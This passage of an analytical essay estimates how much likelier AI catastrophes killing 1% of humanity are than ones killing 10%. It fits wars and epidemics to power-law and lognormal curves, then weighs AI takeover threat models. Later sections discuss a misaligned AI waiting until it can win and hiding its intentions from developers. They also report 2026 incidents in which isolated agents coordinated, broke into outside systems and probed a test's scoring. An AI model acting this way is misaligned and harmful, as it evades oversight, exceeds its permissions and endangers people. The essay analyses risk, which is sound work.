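| Violent conflicts, scaled to today's population | AD 1–2015 | 565 | 145,000 | ξ 1.59 ± 0.13 | 0.63 | 4.3 (3.8–4.8) |
| Epidemics, deaths | 429 BC–2020 | 72 | 200,000 | ξ 1.62 ± 0.52 | 0.62 | 4.1 (2.9–8.1) |
| Epidemics, yearly intensity | since 1600 | | | tail 0.71 | 0.71 | 5.1 |
| Earthquakes | 1900–2013 | 912 | 1,000 | density 1.51 ± 0.05 | 0.51 | 3.2 (2.9–3.6) |
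| Storms | 1900–2013 | 2,653 | 100 | density 1.65 ± 0.03 | 0.65 | 4.5 (4.2–4.8) |
| Wildfires | 1900–2013 | 146 | 50 | density 1.51 ± 0.01 | 0.51 | 3.2 (3.2–3.3) |
| Miscellaneous accidents | 1900–2013 | 1,062 | 100 | density 1.81 ± 0.12 | 0.81 | 6.5 (4.9–8.5) |
| All disasters | 1900–2013 | 16,295 | 5,000 | density 1.48 ± 0.03 | 0.48 | 3.0 (2.8–3.2) |

The agreement is close, but some rows deserve much more weight than others. The wildfires have the smallest error, but all 146 of them together killed only 3,665 people, so we can't learn anything from them about 83 million deaths. Even the 16,295 disasters killed only 38 million people in total. The wars also overlap, since the same conflicts appear in several databases. The 1,957 conflicts are presumably single years of fighting, because *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) counts only 264 civil wars in the same dataset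 over the same years.

That paper still uses Clauset's 1.53 for wars between states. It finds that civil wars have lower tolls overall and include fewer very large ones. The factor may therefore be higher than 3.4 for civil wars, because m depends on how rare the largest events are compared with the rest.

Cirillo and Taleb's results hold up well when they alter their data. They randomly removed up to 10% of the conflicts above the threshold, repeated this 100,000 times, and found that ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the samples. A ξ above 1 means a tail exponent below 1, and therefore a factor below 10. For the epidemics, they varied every death toll by up to 20% in either direction, and ξ stayed above 1 every time.

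The much steeper exponents in this literature describe separate attacks and battles within a single war rather than whole wars. Spagat, van Weezel and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict*, report a density exponent of about 2.5 for these smaller events, which makes m about 32, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars.

They explain the difference with a simulation. They generated attacks with exponents scattered around 2.5, added the attacks up into 1,000 wars of varying length, and fitted a power law to samples of the totals. The exponents for whole wars were between 1.5 and 1.7, as in the real data. A few simulated wars had both unusually many attacks and an unusually high share of large ones, and those wars flattened the curve.

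LEAP's definition adds up deaths over five years, so whole wars are a better comparison than single attacks. Someone who pictures an AI catastrophe as a single attack has reason to use a steeper curve, but the attacks in these datasets killed far fewer people than 1% of humanity.

### What the ceiling of 100% does

A power law has no upper limit, but a catastrophe can't kill more than 100% of people. With a tail exponent of 0.53, about 30% of the events that kill at least 10% would kill more than 100% (10^−0.53 = 0.30), so the calculation has to reassign that probability to death tolls of 100% or less.

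One option is to treat them all as events that kill everyone. They still count toward both thresholds, so m stays at 3.4. The other is to truncate the curve, which means deleting everything above 100% and keeping the rest in proportion. The factor is then

m = (1 − 100^(−α)) / (10^(−α) − 100^(−α)) = 0.913 / 0.208 = 4.4

Truncation always adds exactly 1 to the factor. On a power law, events that kill between 1% and 10% are 10^α times as common as events that kill between 10% and 100%. After truncation there is nothing else above 1%, so

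m = 1 + 10^α

As α approaches zero, the two groups become equally common and m approaches 2. Without truncation, m would approach 1, because nearly every event that passed 10% would also pass 100%.

Cirillo and Taleb have a more elaborate solution, which they developed for a different purpose, to estimate the true average toll. A power law with a tail exponent below 1 has an infinite average, which is impossible for a toll that can't exceed the world population. Their method has four steps.

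1. Choose a lower limit L, the smallest toll of interest, and an upper limit H, the world population. They used 7.2 billion for wars and 7.7 billion for epidemics.

2. Replace each toll Y with a transformed toll Z that has no upper limit:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

3. Fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the transformed tolls, where an infinite average is no longer a contradiction.

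4. Turn the fitted curve back into real tolls, which can never exceed H:

Y = H − (H − L) × e^((L − Z)/H)

With tolls in percent and L small enough to ignore, Z is −100 × ln(1 − Y/100), the same function that converts a probability into a hazard. A toll of 1% becomes 1.005, 10% becomes 10.5, 50% becomes 69, 95% becomes 300, and 100% becomes infinite. The transformation barely changes any toll in the historical record, but it stretches the last few percent enormously.

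For the rescaling factor, all we need are the transformed values of the two thresholds. With an exponent of 0.53,

m = (10.54 / 1.005)^0.53 = 3.5

so the result is very close to the factor without any ceiling. What the ceiling changes a great deal is the share of 10% catastrophes that turn out to kill nearly everyone.

| Treatment of the ceiling, with α = 0.53 | m | Share of 10% events that kill at least 95% |
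|---|---|---|
| Count the excess as everyone dying | 3.4 | 30% |
| Cirillo and Taleb's transformation | 3.5 | 17% |
| Truncate at 100% | 4.4 | 1% |

Historical data can't show which row is right. Corral (2020) points out in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* that the transformation raises the largest recorded epidemic toll only from 137.5 million to 138.7 million, so the curve fits the data equally well with or without it. Corral adds that results for extreme tolls depend on how the curve bends near its limit, and that researchers shouldn't simply assume the shape of that bend.

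The transformation does matter for the averages that Cirillo and Taleb wanted to estimate. For wars above their rescaled threshold of 145,000 deaths, it gives an average toll of 37 million, compared with 18 million in the data. The difference comes from enormous wars that haven't happened but are possible under the fitted curve.

### A lognormal curve for the same epidemics

Corral also disputes the power law itself. He refitted the same 72 epidemics and found a tail exponent of 0.34 for those above about 33,000 deaths. When he raised the cut-off to about 360,000 deaths, the exponent rose to 0.45, and at the highest cut-offs it passed 1. This means m rises from 2.2 to 2.8 to more than 10. If the tail followed a true power law, the exponent shouldn't climb steadily as the cut-off rises.

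Cirillo and Taleb's curve allows for part of the drift. It is a generalized Pareto distribution, which is flatter just above its threshold and reaches its full steepness only at much larger tolls. It therefore gives 0.62 for epidemics, where a straight power law gives 0.45 or less. The curve eventually stops steepening, but Corral's preferred alternative never does.

That alternative, a truncated lognormal starting at 1,000 deaths, fits all 72 epidemics. In a likelihood test, it fits the 21 largest no better than a power law does, but it fits significantly better when more epidemics are included. When Corral ran the same test on data simulated from a lognormal, a power law again fit the largest events just as well. So the power law's good fit to the largest epidemics isn't evidence that it is the right distribution.

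He fitted one version to shares of the world population, which makes the factor easy to calculate. In that version, the natural logarithm of the share has a mean of −10.10 and a standard deviation of 4.04.

For 1%: (ln 0.01 + 10.10) / 4.04 = 1.36 standard deviations above the mean, which a normal variable exceeds with probability 8.69%

For 10%: (ln 0.10 + 10.10) / 4.04 = 1.93 standard deviations above the mean, which it exceeds with probability 2.68%

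m = 8.69 / 2.68 = 3.2

The lower cut-off scales both probabilities equally, so it cancels out of their ratio. From 0.1% to 1%, the same curve gives a factor of only 2.5. Truncating the curve at 100% would raise the factor of 3.2 to 3.9.

So far, the lognormal gives nearly the same factors as the power laws. But Corral's other two versions, which he fitted to numbers of deaths, give much higher factors between 83 million and 830 million deaths.

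| Version of the epidemic data | Power-law tail exponent | m from the power law | m from the lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 epidemics, shares of population | 0.351 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 72 epidemics, deaths | 0.344 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, deaths | 0.325 | 2.1 | 9.0 |

The shorter period leaves out the Black Death, the largest epidemic on the list. If the chance that AI kills 10% of people is 2%, the factors in this table put the chance that it kills 1% of people between 4% and 17%. All six curves passed his goodness-of-fit tests, so the choice of curve matters more here than the standard error of any single fit.

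Corral does see a theoretical case for a power law. In a simple model of contagion, each infected person infects R others on average. Outbreaks stay small when R is below 1, and either die out or grow without limit when it is above 1. Their sizes follow a power law, with a tail exponent of 0.5, only when R is exactly 1. Societies respond to large epidemics with measures that push R down toward 1, so these epidemics might end up near that point. An exponent of 0.5 would make m 3.2. Corral calls the model highly idealized and notes that superspreaders, people who infect unusually many others, can raise the exponent.

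He is more critical of the records. Between 735 and 1485, the list of epidemics contains only the Black Death. A survey of Spanish history alone includes ten epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that the list omits. Cirillo and Taleb's resampling removes events at random, so it can't correct for missing ones. If the missing epidemics are mostly smaller ones, the fitted exponents are too low and so is m. Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that their list of conflicts is also incomplete, but argue that historians are unlikely to have missed a war that killed a million people, at least in Europe, Asia and Africa.

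### Deaths or shares of the population

On a pure power law, a tenfold change in the toll changes the probability by the same factor whether we count deaths or percentages of the population. In practice the choice changes the data, because scaling old events to today's population makes them much larger. Scaling raises Cirillo and Taleb's figure for the Black Death from 137.5 million deaths to 2.7 billion. For their conflicts, the factor differs little, at 4.6 for deaths and 4.3 for scaled tolls.

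With a lognormal, it makes a large difference whether events are measured in deaths or as shares of the world population, because the slope depends on the position on the curve. Killing 10% of people today would mean 830 million deaths, six times the toll of the worst recorded epidemic, which is far out where the curve is steep. But two epidemics have already killed more than 10% of the population of their time, so 10% is less far out on a curve fitted to shares.

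Clauset objects to scaling by population because it assumes that everyone alive contributes equally to the violence, wherever they live, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. He finds little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Scaling also nearly always produces an apparent decline in violence, because the population has risen so much. Corral asks why the plague of Athens should be compared with the world's population rather than Greece's.

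Shares seem the better choice for this calculation, although these are good objections to using them to study what causes wars. LEAP asked its experts about a share of humanity, and a catastrophe that could kill 10% of people would presumably be global, so its toll would tend to grow with the world's population. Still, the fits to deaths suggest that m could be well above 5.

### How little the data show between 1% and 10%

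Most of the fits' precision comes from events much smaller than the ones in question. The largest toll in Clauset's data is 16.6 million battle deaths in the Second World War, about 0.7% of the people alive at the time. So none of the 95 wars reaches 1% by that measure, and the whole range from 1% to 10% is extrapolation. The model gives a war the size of the Second World War every 161 years on average. Extended to larger wars, it gives one with 83 million battle deaths about every 380 years and one with 830 million about every 1,300.

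Counting all deaths helps a little. In Cirillo and Taleb's list, the Second World War killed 3.2% of the world's population. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 5.4% by their middle estimate, but estimates range from 8 million to 36 million deaths (3% to 15%). The wars of China's Three Kingdoms period are the only clear case above 10%, at 19%, but historians count several decades of fighting as that one event. Those wars are very unlikely to have killed 10% within any five years.

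Seven of the epidemics killed at least 1% of the people alive at the time, and two of those killed at least 10%. That gives a factor of 7 / 2 = 3.5, in line with the fits. But a standard 95% interval for a proportion of two in seven runs from 4% to 71%, which corresponds to factors from 1.4 to 27. Several of the seven also lasted far longer than five years, such as the third plague pandemic, which ran from 1855 to 1960.

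There are more events at lower death tolls. Cirillo and Taleb give the average number of years between conflicts above various tolls, and dividing one of these waiting times by another shows how much rarer the deadlier conflicts are, without fitting a curve.

| Tenfold step in the toll | Factor, deaths | Factor, scaled to today's population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 5 million | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| 1 to 10 million | 3.9 | 3.9 |
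| 2 to 20 million | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 5 to 50 million | 3.7 | 3.0 |

These factors are steady and show no sign of the steepening that a lognormal would produce. But 50 million in the scaled column is only 0.7% of the 7.2 billion people alive in 2015, so the table stops where the range of interest begins. Using 3 or 4 for the next step assumes that the pattern continues.

A possible change in the frequency of war is less of a problem. Many scholars believe that large wars became rarer after 1945. Clauset finds that this could easily be chance, since his model with a constant underlying rate produces a peace at least as long in most simulations. Even if he is wrong, m would stay the same if wars of all sizes became rarer by the same proportion. It would change only if the ratio of very large wars to large wars changed, and there have been far too few very large wars to detect that.

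### A precedent for extrapolating this far

Researchers have stretched power laws much further than this. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used them to estimate the chance that biological weapons cause human extinction. For attacks with biological or chemical weapons they took a tail exponent of 0.5 from earlier work, which makes the chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people

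(5 billion)^(−0.5) = 0.000014

They assumed one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that an attack of that size would lead to extinction, which gives an annual extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

For war they used an exponent of 0.41, which means that one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. If a new war starts every two years, biological weapons have a 10% chance of causing the deaths, and extinction has a 10% chance of following, the annual risk of extinction is 5 in 10 million. The 0.41 seems to come from a 2003 study by Lars-Erik Cederman. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti give that study's exponent as about 1.4. Both figures are correct, because 0.41 is the tail exponent and 1.4 is the density exponent.

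The two exponents would make m 3.2 for attacks and 2.6 for wars, close to the other fits. But a small error in an exponent has a larger effect over a longer range. The difference between 0.5 and 0.41 changes the answer more than sevenfold over the nearly ten tenfold steps from one death to 5 billion, but only by about a fifth over the single step from 10% to 1%.

Their result also depends on where the power law starts. They ran it down to a single death, whereas Clauset's holds only above 7,061 deaths. If the curve starts there instead, with his exponent and the 51 of 95 wars above that threshold, the share of wars that kill more than 5 billion people is about four times as high as theirs, even though his curve is steeper. The starting point doesn't affect m, because it cancels.

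Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their method naive and offer the results as first guesses, useful for comparing orders of magnitude. They warn that data on war provide little information about biological weapons in particular, and that their estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Their most serious reservation, which also applies to any estimate for AI, is that a curve fitted to past attacks and wars leaves out technology that makes the worst weapons much easier to build, which they consider the main source of future risk. If new technology made very large catastrophes more common without adding as many medium-sized ones, the true factor would be lower than the one estimated from past events.

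## Whether AI catastrophes would kill few people or nearly everyone

Many of the people who worry most about AI think an AI catastrophe would kill either few people or nearly everyone, which would put the rescaling factor m close to 1.

The claim that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone may well be right if an AI deliberately seizes control. The argument is much weaker for failed takeover attempts, and for wars and pandemics that people start with AI's help. These could account for most of the catastrophes that kill between 1% and 10% of humanity, so the answer depends heavily on which kinds of catastrophe a forecast includes.

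### The all-or-nothing argument

On Manifold, a site where users bet on future events, the market *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths to occur within three months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, commented that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. The market could pay out only if AI killed about half a billion people and Manifold survived, which he thought not very likely. If that did happen, he thought the most likely cause was somebody using an AI well short of superintelligence to create a pandemic, and he wondered whether that would count.

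Another user asked Yudkowsky why the deaths should be bimodal, and which part of his model makes the outcome jump from killing nobody to killing everybody. The work he published with Nate Soares, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that the jump comes from whether the AI would win.

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), on the book's website, argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being hominids didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. Superintelligence here means an AI so much more capable than humanity that we would lose any conflict with it. The article argues that such an AI would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop at the last second, so any disaster that leaves people alive to learn from it almost has to come from a much weaker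 AI.

Another page on the site, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, divides the future at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone. Researchers can only test AI systems before that point, but the systems have to be safe after it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a co-worker the mock dictator of a town to test whether he would be a safe dictator of the country. He might behave well in the town only because the townspeople can still beat him up.

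The argument for a bimodal curve needs four premises, which they don't set out in this form:

1. An AI that can kill hundreds of millions of people while the rest fight back can also kill the rest.
2. An AI that can't do this will wait until it can, because a failed attack would get it shut down.
3. AI moves quickly from being too weak to being strong enough, so it spends little time able to do only moderate damage.
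4. An AI that can kill everyone will do so.

John Clark Levin adds an analogy with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50% of the passengers, because few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill about half of them. Levin thinks that few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would likewise kill about half of humanity, and that an AI growing exponentially more powerful could soon have far more than enough power to kill everyone.

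Levin also argues that defenses tend to hold until they fail completely. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. People would fight an AI that was about to boil the oceans, so either they would defeat it early or it would exterminate them to remove the threat.

Levin's forecast for superintelligence is a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance of extinction or something close to it. That puts p1 at 37% and p10 somewhere between 29% and 37%, depending on how the 8% is spread. At most,

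m = 37 / 29 = 1.3

and if half of the 8% lies below the 10% threshold, m is 1.1. Applied to the LEAP experts' 2% by 2050, these factors give 2.6% and 2.2%, compared with 6.6% from the wars between states.

### Starting from the power law

The opposite approach assumes a power law unless there is strong evidence against it. Plagues, wars and financial crashes all produce many small disasters and a few enormous ones, and AI disasters might be distributed even more unevenly. But on this view, thought experiments about systems that nobody has built aren't strong enough evidence for a nearly binary distribution, in which AI kills a few people in car accidents for some years and then kills 8 billion at once.

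Fitting a power law to past catastrophes is a reasonable place to start, but it supports weaker conclusions than it seems to. The fitted curves are mostly extrapolation between 1% and 10% of people killed, and they don't rule out catastrophes that kill nearly everyone. The power law is also based on plagues and financial crashes, which don't involve an intent to kill, whereas an AI catastrophe might. Wars are a closer comparison, but few of the people who fought them wanted to kill everyone on the other side, let alone everyone on Earth.

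The better evidence for a continuous curve is that the premises fail for some kinds of catastrophe. The claim that anything able to kill hundreds of millions could kill everyone is false of viruses. The 1918 influenza killed somewhere between 1% and 5% of humanity without any ability to win a conflict. Neither a terrorist who releases an AI-designed virus nor the AI that helped design it needs the ability to defeat the survivors. Yudkowsky concedes this by making an exception for pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares also give the example of a terrorist whose AI-built bioweapon "decimates the population", which literally means killing 10% of it.

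A related weakness of the airliner analogy is that everyone on an airliner experiences nearly the same crash, whereas people are spread over the whole planet. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an unprecedented global disaster wouldn't automatically kill everyone, because populations live far apart in different conditions and some could adapt. Someone who predicts extinction therefore also has to show why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail, and evidence for one step of the scenario isn't evidence for the others.

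That objection is much weaker if the AI deliberately hunts down survivors than if the AI, or the person using it, starts something and then loses control of it. Levin's point about defenses is also doubtful as a general rule, because the Black Death struck societies with hardly any effective medicine and still left most of humanity alive.

### Whether a weaker AI would wait

How many medium-sized catastrophes come from failed takeovers depends mostly on how sure of success an AI needs to be before it acts. Suppose an AI makes one attempt, that success kills everyone, and that half of failed attempts kill between 1% and 10% of people while the other half kill fewer. If s is the chance of success at the moment the AI acts, then p10 is proportional to s and q to half of (1 − s), so

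m = 1 + 0.5 × (1 − s) / s

| Chance of success when the AI acts | m |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.03 |
| 50% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 5.5 |

The split of failed attempts is a guess, but the pattern doesn't depend much on it. The curve is all-or-nothing if an AI waits until it is nearly certain to win, and at least as steep as the curves for wars if it acts with only a 10% chance of winning.

An AI that is a good strategist would presumably wait to attack if waiting improved its chances, but a newer model may replace it first. Waiting would then serve its goals only if its successor shared them. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant who mostly sides with Yudkowsky and Soares accepts that an AI might attack with only a 10% chance of success because it expects more powerful AIs to come later.

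An opponent of the all-or-nothing view in the same discussion doubts that a whole series of models could hide their intentions while waiting for a chance to take over. They would have to hide them perfectly before they were perfect at anything else, while companies gave them more and more responsibility. The opponent therefore expects increasingly large failures, with many missed opportunities to correct them instead of one. Abilities in hacking, biology and other fields would also develop at different times, so an AI could be dangerous in one field before it could take over the world.

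The reply is that developers can fix only the failures they see. An AI might not think about taking over until it could succeed, and nobody can test that safely. *A non-review* also argues that steady progress doesn't remove the gap between mistakes people can learn from and mistakes that kill them. This is right, and it means the third premise, quick progress, isn't strictly necessary. If AI systems were perfectly patient, the curve could be bimodal even if their abilities grew slowly.

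But perfect patience also requires good judgment. An AI that thinks it has a 95% chance of success but really has 50% belongs in the middle row of the table. Among many AIs, the first to act will tend to be those that most overestimate their chances, and these are probably not the most capable. As a last argument for bimodality, Levin expects some rogue AIs to act irrationally, as today's models do when they slip into delusional or malicious personas, and to try to kill everyone even at great risk to themselves. Such an AI may be more likely to aim at extinction, but it is also less likely to wait until it can achieve it.

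### What the incidents of 2026 add

AI agents have already broken into real computer systems, though they can't yet take over the world. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

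Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). One model made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Nobody is known to have died in these incidents.

They do count against the idea that AI would show no dangerous behavior until it could win. Taking them as proof that AI risk will grow gradually, as some people have, seems too strong, because the agents weren't trying to take over. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring system worked.

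This fits the description of current models in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a computer scientist's essay that distinguishes the ways AI could go wrong. According to the essay, when current models misbehave, they are usually still pursuing the task they were given, for example by exploiting a loophole or ignoring obvious limits, and don't seem to be secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. The essay calls this "bounded misalignment" and says it could still cause great harm in high-stakes settings. If models did develop secret goals, the computer scientist expects some warning signs before a takeover.

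The incidents also fit the view of Yudkowsky and Soares, who predicted that AIs would try harder to escape over time while still too weak to be dangerous, and that each new attempt would seem like old news. Both sides therefore expected failures like these, and they disagree about what lies between such failures and extinction. An incident with no deaths provides almost no evidence about the slope of the severity curve at 83 million deaths, which is nearly eight tenfold steps above a single death.

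A few AI incidents with deaths in the thousands or millions would be much more informative. Less deadly incidents might come fairly soon. If AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought there was a 25% chance that the first would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. But many such events might qualify because of the damage and kill hardly anyone.

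### How many people a successful takeover would kill

People also disagree about whether an AI that could kill everyone would do so. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, accepts that a misaligned AI might take over, but rejects the view that it would then almost certainly kill everyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of living people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls these notes low-effort and very speculative. By a takeover, he means that AIs seize effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions.

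Greenblatt divides the deaths by cause:

| Cause of death, given a takeover | Chance of mass death | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth that makes Earth uninhabitable | 25% | 15% |
| AI that actively wants to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | not given; 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial growth doesn't cause extinction. Adding the causes gives a chance of extinction a little under 25%. In the other 75% of takeovers, about 35% of people die on average, so the overall average is

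0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% = 51%, or about half.

In these scenarios, an AI that cared nothing for people would kill them by using up the planet for industrial growth. But Greenblatt argues that keeping people alive would delay the AI's expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. It would lose less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a tiny reason to spare people might be enough. The AI might care about them slightly, or expect someone else, such as an alien civilization, to reward it for sparing them. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has some such motive and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough, so the chance that small motives exist and suffice is about 70%.

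Critics in the discussion below the notes think he misunderstands what a slight preference would do. A billionth of the universe the AI could reach might still be an entire galaxy, and an AI that slightly likes people might always prefer the extra galaxy. Similarly, a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents doesn't spend 1% of the budget on apples.

Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a small share of what it has. Humans often care about others this way. Even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. His critics answer that human minds are a poor guide to what an AI would want. There doesn't seem to be any evidence yet that could settle this. Greenblatt later became somewhat more pessimistic and put the chance that industrial growth kills more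 than half of humanity at about 35%.

The rescaling factor m, though, is the same whether a takeover kills half of humanity or all of it. Only takeovers that kill between 1% and 10% of people raise m, and Greenblatt's averages limit how common those can be.

To find the limit, take his original figures and suppose that as many non-extinction takeovers as possible kill just under 10%. The average toll must still be 35%, so the rest have to kill nearly everyone. If f is the share that does,

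f × 100% + (1 − f) × 10% = 35%, and so f = 28%.

The chance that a takeover kills at least 10% is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.28 = 46%. Even if every other takeover kills at least 1%,

m = 100 / 46 = 2.2

and any less extreme spread of deaths gives a lower number. Levin expects a takeover to kill 89% of people on average and Greenblatt expects about 50%, yet one implies a factor of at most 1.3 and the other at most 2.2. Both are well below the 3 to 5 that most wars and epidemics suggest.

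These limits apply only to takeovers that succeed. Greenblatt also notes that earlier failed attempts might kill many people, and that this is more likely if there are many rogue AIs in different situations, because at least one of them may benefit from a pandemic. He is also very uncertain about the takeover itself, which could kill most people or almost nobody. A weaker AI has more reason to kill because human resistance is a greater threat to it, but killing people can also provoke a stronger response or drive away its human allies. Human coups usually kill a small share of the population, partly because their leaders want subjects to rule, and an AI might not.

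The forecasts are also hard to compare because Greenblatt counts extinction within 300 years of a takeover, whereas LEAP counts deaths over five years. If a takeover killed half of humanity at an even pace over 50 years, about 5% of the original population would die in each five-year period. LEAP would count this as a 1% catastrophe but not a 10% one, despite billions of deaths. Greenblatt seems to expect much faster industrial growth than this scenario implies, so such slow takeovers probably add little to the middle of the curve.

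### Whether warnings would stop catastrophes below 10%

In LEAP's ninth survey, forecasters disagreed about how likely an AI catastrophe was to kill at least 10% of people. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some expected warning events to lead to protective rules before that many people died.

If they are right, the effect on m depends on how deadly the warnings are. Suppose there would be, without any response, a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe kills at least 1% of people and a 3% chance that one kills at least 10%, so m is 3.3. Now suppose governments react in time to prevent half of the larger catastrophes.

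| Response | p1 | p10 | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 3.3 |
| Small disasters lead to rules that halve the risk at every toll | 5% | 1.5% | 3.3 |
| Governments act only after more than 1% have died, and stop half of the larger catastrophes below 10% | 10% | 1.5% | 6.7 |

In the last row, governments stop the catastrophes before they kill 10% of people, but each still kills more than 83 million, or about 1%. So a forecaster who gives a low probability for 10% because a disaster as deadly as the First World War would make governments act should give a much higher probability for 1%. This reasoning doesn't apply to a forecaster who expects a few thousand deaths to be enough to make governments act.

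The same survey suggests that governments may act well before 83 million people die. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Governments could do this without a catastrophe, though restricting one release is much less than controlling the technology.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that warnings would help much. Governments have not stopped research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though COVID-19 killed millions and researchers still dispute whether it came from a laboratory. They suggest that after an AI-built bioweapon, AI companies might argue that the world needs better AI to defend against pandemics. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* raises the possibility that a severe pandemic could leave society too burdened to govern AI but barely slow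 AI development. In that case a medium-sized catastrophe would make a near-total one more likely, which would lower m because the worst event by 2050 would more often be near-total.

Warnings also can't limit the death toll of a single fast event in the same way. New rules for AI laboratories wouldn't slow a virus that is already spreading. Vaccines and stay-at-home orders might keep it from killing 10% of people, but the historical record of epidemics already partly reflects those defenses. And a superintelligence might give no warning, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

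### Severity by pathway

The two sides are often talking about different catastrophes. People who expect all-or-nothing outcomes are mostly thinking of takeovers, while the best evidence for the power law comes from wars and pandemics. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* and Sienicki and Sienicki both distinguish AI systems that pursue unintended goals from people who misuse AI. Combining their categories with the historical fits gives the following rough picture.

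| Pathway | Likely death tolls | m |
|---|---|---|
| Successful misaligned takeover | Few people, or a large share of humanity | 1 to 2.2 |
| Failed takeover | Anything from none to a large share | Unknown, possibly above 5 |
| Pandemic started with AI's help | Like past epidemics, unless the virus is designed to be deadlier | About 3 to 9 |
| War caused or worsened by AI | Like past wars, except for nuclear war | About 3 to 5 |
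| Accident in infrastructure or other systems | Almost always far below 1% | Probably high, but both probabilities are tiny |

The historical curve is useful for pandemics because natural and artificial viruses are limited by the same things, such as distance, immunity and how people react. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* says that lack of knowledge holds attackers back more with biological weapons than with other mass-casualty weapons, because many people may be able to get the materials and equipment. AI could supply that knowledge and make attacks more frequent, but this would hardly change m unless AI also made the attacks deadlier. If an attacker used AI to find a virus far worse than any natural one, the curve would flatten and m would move closer to 1.

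For wars, m depends on whether they go nuclear. In the discussion of Greenblatt's notes, one participant worried that a rogue AI could start a nuclear war by faking human messages, then use the destruction to take over. Someone replied with a guess that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than 1 billion people directly and less than 25% of humanity in total. A billion is about 12% of the world population, so the death toll could easily be above or below 10%. If half of nuclear wars that killed at least 1% also killed at least 10%, m for nuclear war would be 2, lower than any of the factors from ordinary wars.

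Accidents are probably the most common pathway to an AI catastrophe, but the least important one here. LEAP's forecasters most often expected a major AI harm event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Fewer expected it to come from deliberate use of AI as a weapon or from transport accidents. But it is hard to see how a power failure or a cyberattack could kill 83 million people unless it lasted for months over much of the world. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures could become more widespread if essential institutions all rely on the same AI models, which might make a failure on that scale possible.

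Some outcomes people fear most from AI hardly appear on a severity curve. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future while most people stay alive, and a small group could use AI to rule everyone else without killing many of them. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* guesses that if AI goes badly, the most likely version is a "hot mess" in which many problems add up and no single event is to blame. So a high probability of disaster in this broader sense doesn't imply a high probability of 83 million deaths in five years.

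A single catastrophe can also involve more than one pathway. In the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI releases a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it more computing power, which it then uses to take over. If people shut the AI down after the virus had spread, the takeover would fail, but the death toll would still be that of a pandemic.

The right factor therefore depends partly on whether the panel took LEAP's phrase "directly caused by AI" in the 10% forecast to include pandemics and wars that humans start. There is good reason to use a higher factor if it did. Otherwise the forecast covers mainly takeovers, and the factor should be not far above 1 unless failed takeover attempts are common.

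## Combining partial and near-total catastrophes in one calculation

Many people expect some AI catastrophes to kill nearly everyone and others to have death tolls like those of past wars and pandemics. They need a rescaling factor between 1 and the 3 to 5 that most historical curves give. The factor depends mainly on the all-or-nothing share, w. This is the fraction of AI catastrophes killing at least 10% of people that result from a process that kills nearly everyone once it succeeds.

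Current forecasts don't require a large w. Metaculus users give a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people will kill at least 95%. A power law with the exponent from wars between states produces about the same number without an all-or-nothing process. In that case, m stays at 3.4, and the LEAP experts' 2% by 2050 still becomes 6.6%.

### The mixture formula

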